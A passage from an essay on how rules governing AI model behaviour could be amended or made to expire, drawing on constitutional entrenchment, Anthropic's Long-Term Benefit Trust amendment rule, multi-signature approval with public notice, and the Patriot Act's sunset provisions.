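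This evidence is suggestive at most, as Qiu and colleagues largely accept. They don't know why the drops occurred, and their measure records what people wrote about, not what they believed. A user could ask about fewer subjects but hold more varied opinions on them. If the feedback is real, though, it creates a problem that none of the four remedies addresses. Key holders and auditors can guard against someone who deliberately changes a norm, but here a mistaken norm would become harder to change because more and more people sincerely agreed with it.

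### Amendment rules and expiry dates

Most constitutions treat permanence as a matter of degree. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes degrees of entrenchment that range from provisional to permanent, and argues that amendment rules let citizens release themselves from a constitution's constraints. In the US, large majorities in Congress and the states can change most of the Constitution, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

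Anthropic has an amendment rule of this kind for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors. The company said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Shareholders can therefore correct a badly designed trust, but the rule also gives the final say to people with a financial interest in the company.

A good amendment rule for an AI norm would probably require several independent signatures, perhaps three out of five, and a period of public notice. Notice gives people who would lose from a change time to find out and organise, as the DAO's waiting period did for its investors. But when a norm is itself doing damage, waiting prolongs the damage, so the rule might let one controller suspend the norm immediately for a few days while the others decide.

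A rule that makes norms easy to strengthen and hard to weaken requires somebody to classify each change, and that person gains much of the power the rule was meant to limit. Such a rule would have worked for OpenAI's ban on white lies, but it would be much less useful for DeepSeek's political censorship, because people disagree about whether removing the censorship weakens the model's norms or repairs them.

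Expiry dates force people to reconsider a norm, though not always carefully. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After briefly extending the deadline, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two. One of the two, a power to collect business records, lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on another extension.

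An expiry date also removes the protection against neglect that a norm gains from being built into software. If a safeguard against biological weapons expired every two years unless a committee renewed it, a missed meeting could be dangerous. A compulsory review is safer there, because the safeguard stays in force until somebody decides to change it. Expiry dates are better suited to exceptions. A payment network could require agents to confirm every purchase, but exempt those under $20 for the next two years. If nobody renewed the exception, agents would start asking customers to confirm even small purchases, and the network would receive complaints the same morning.
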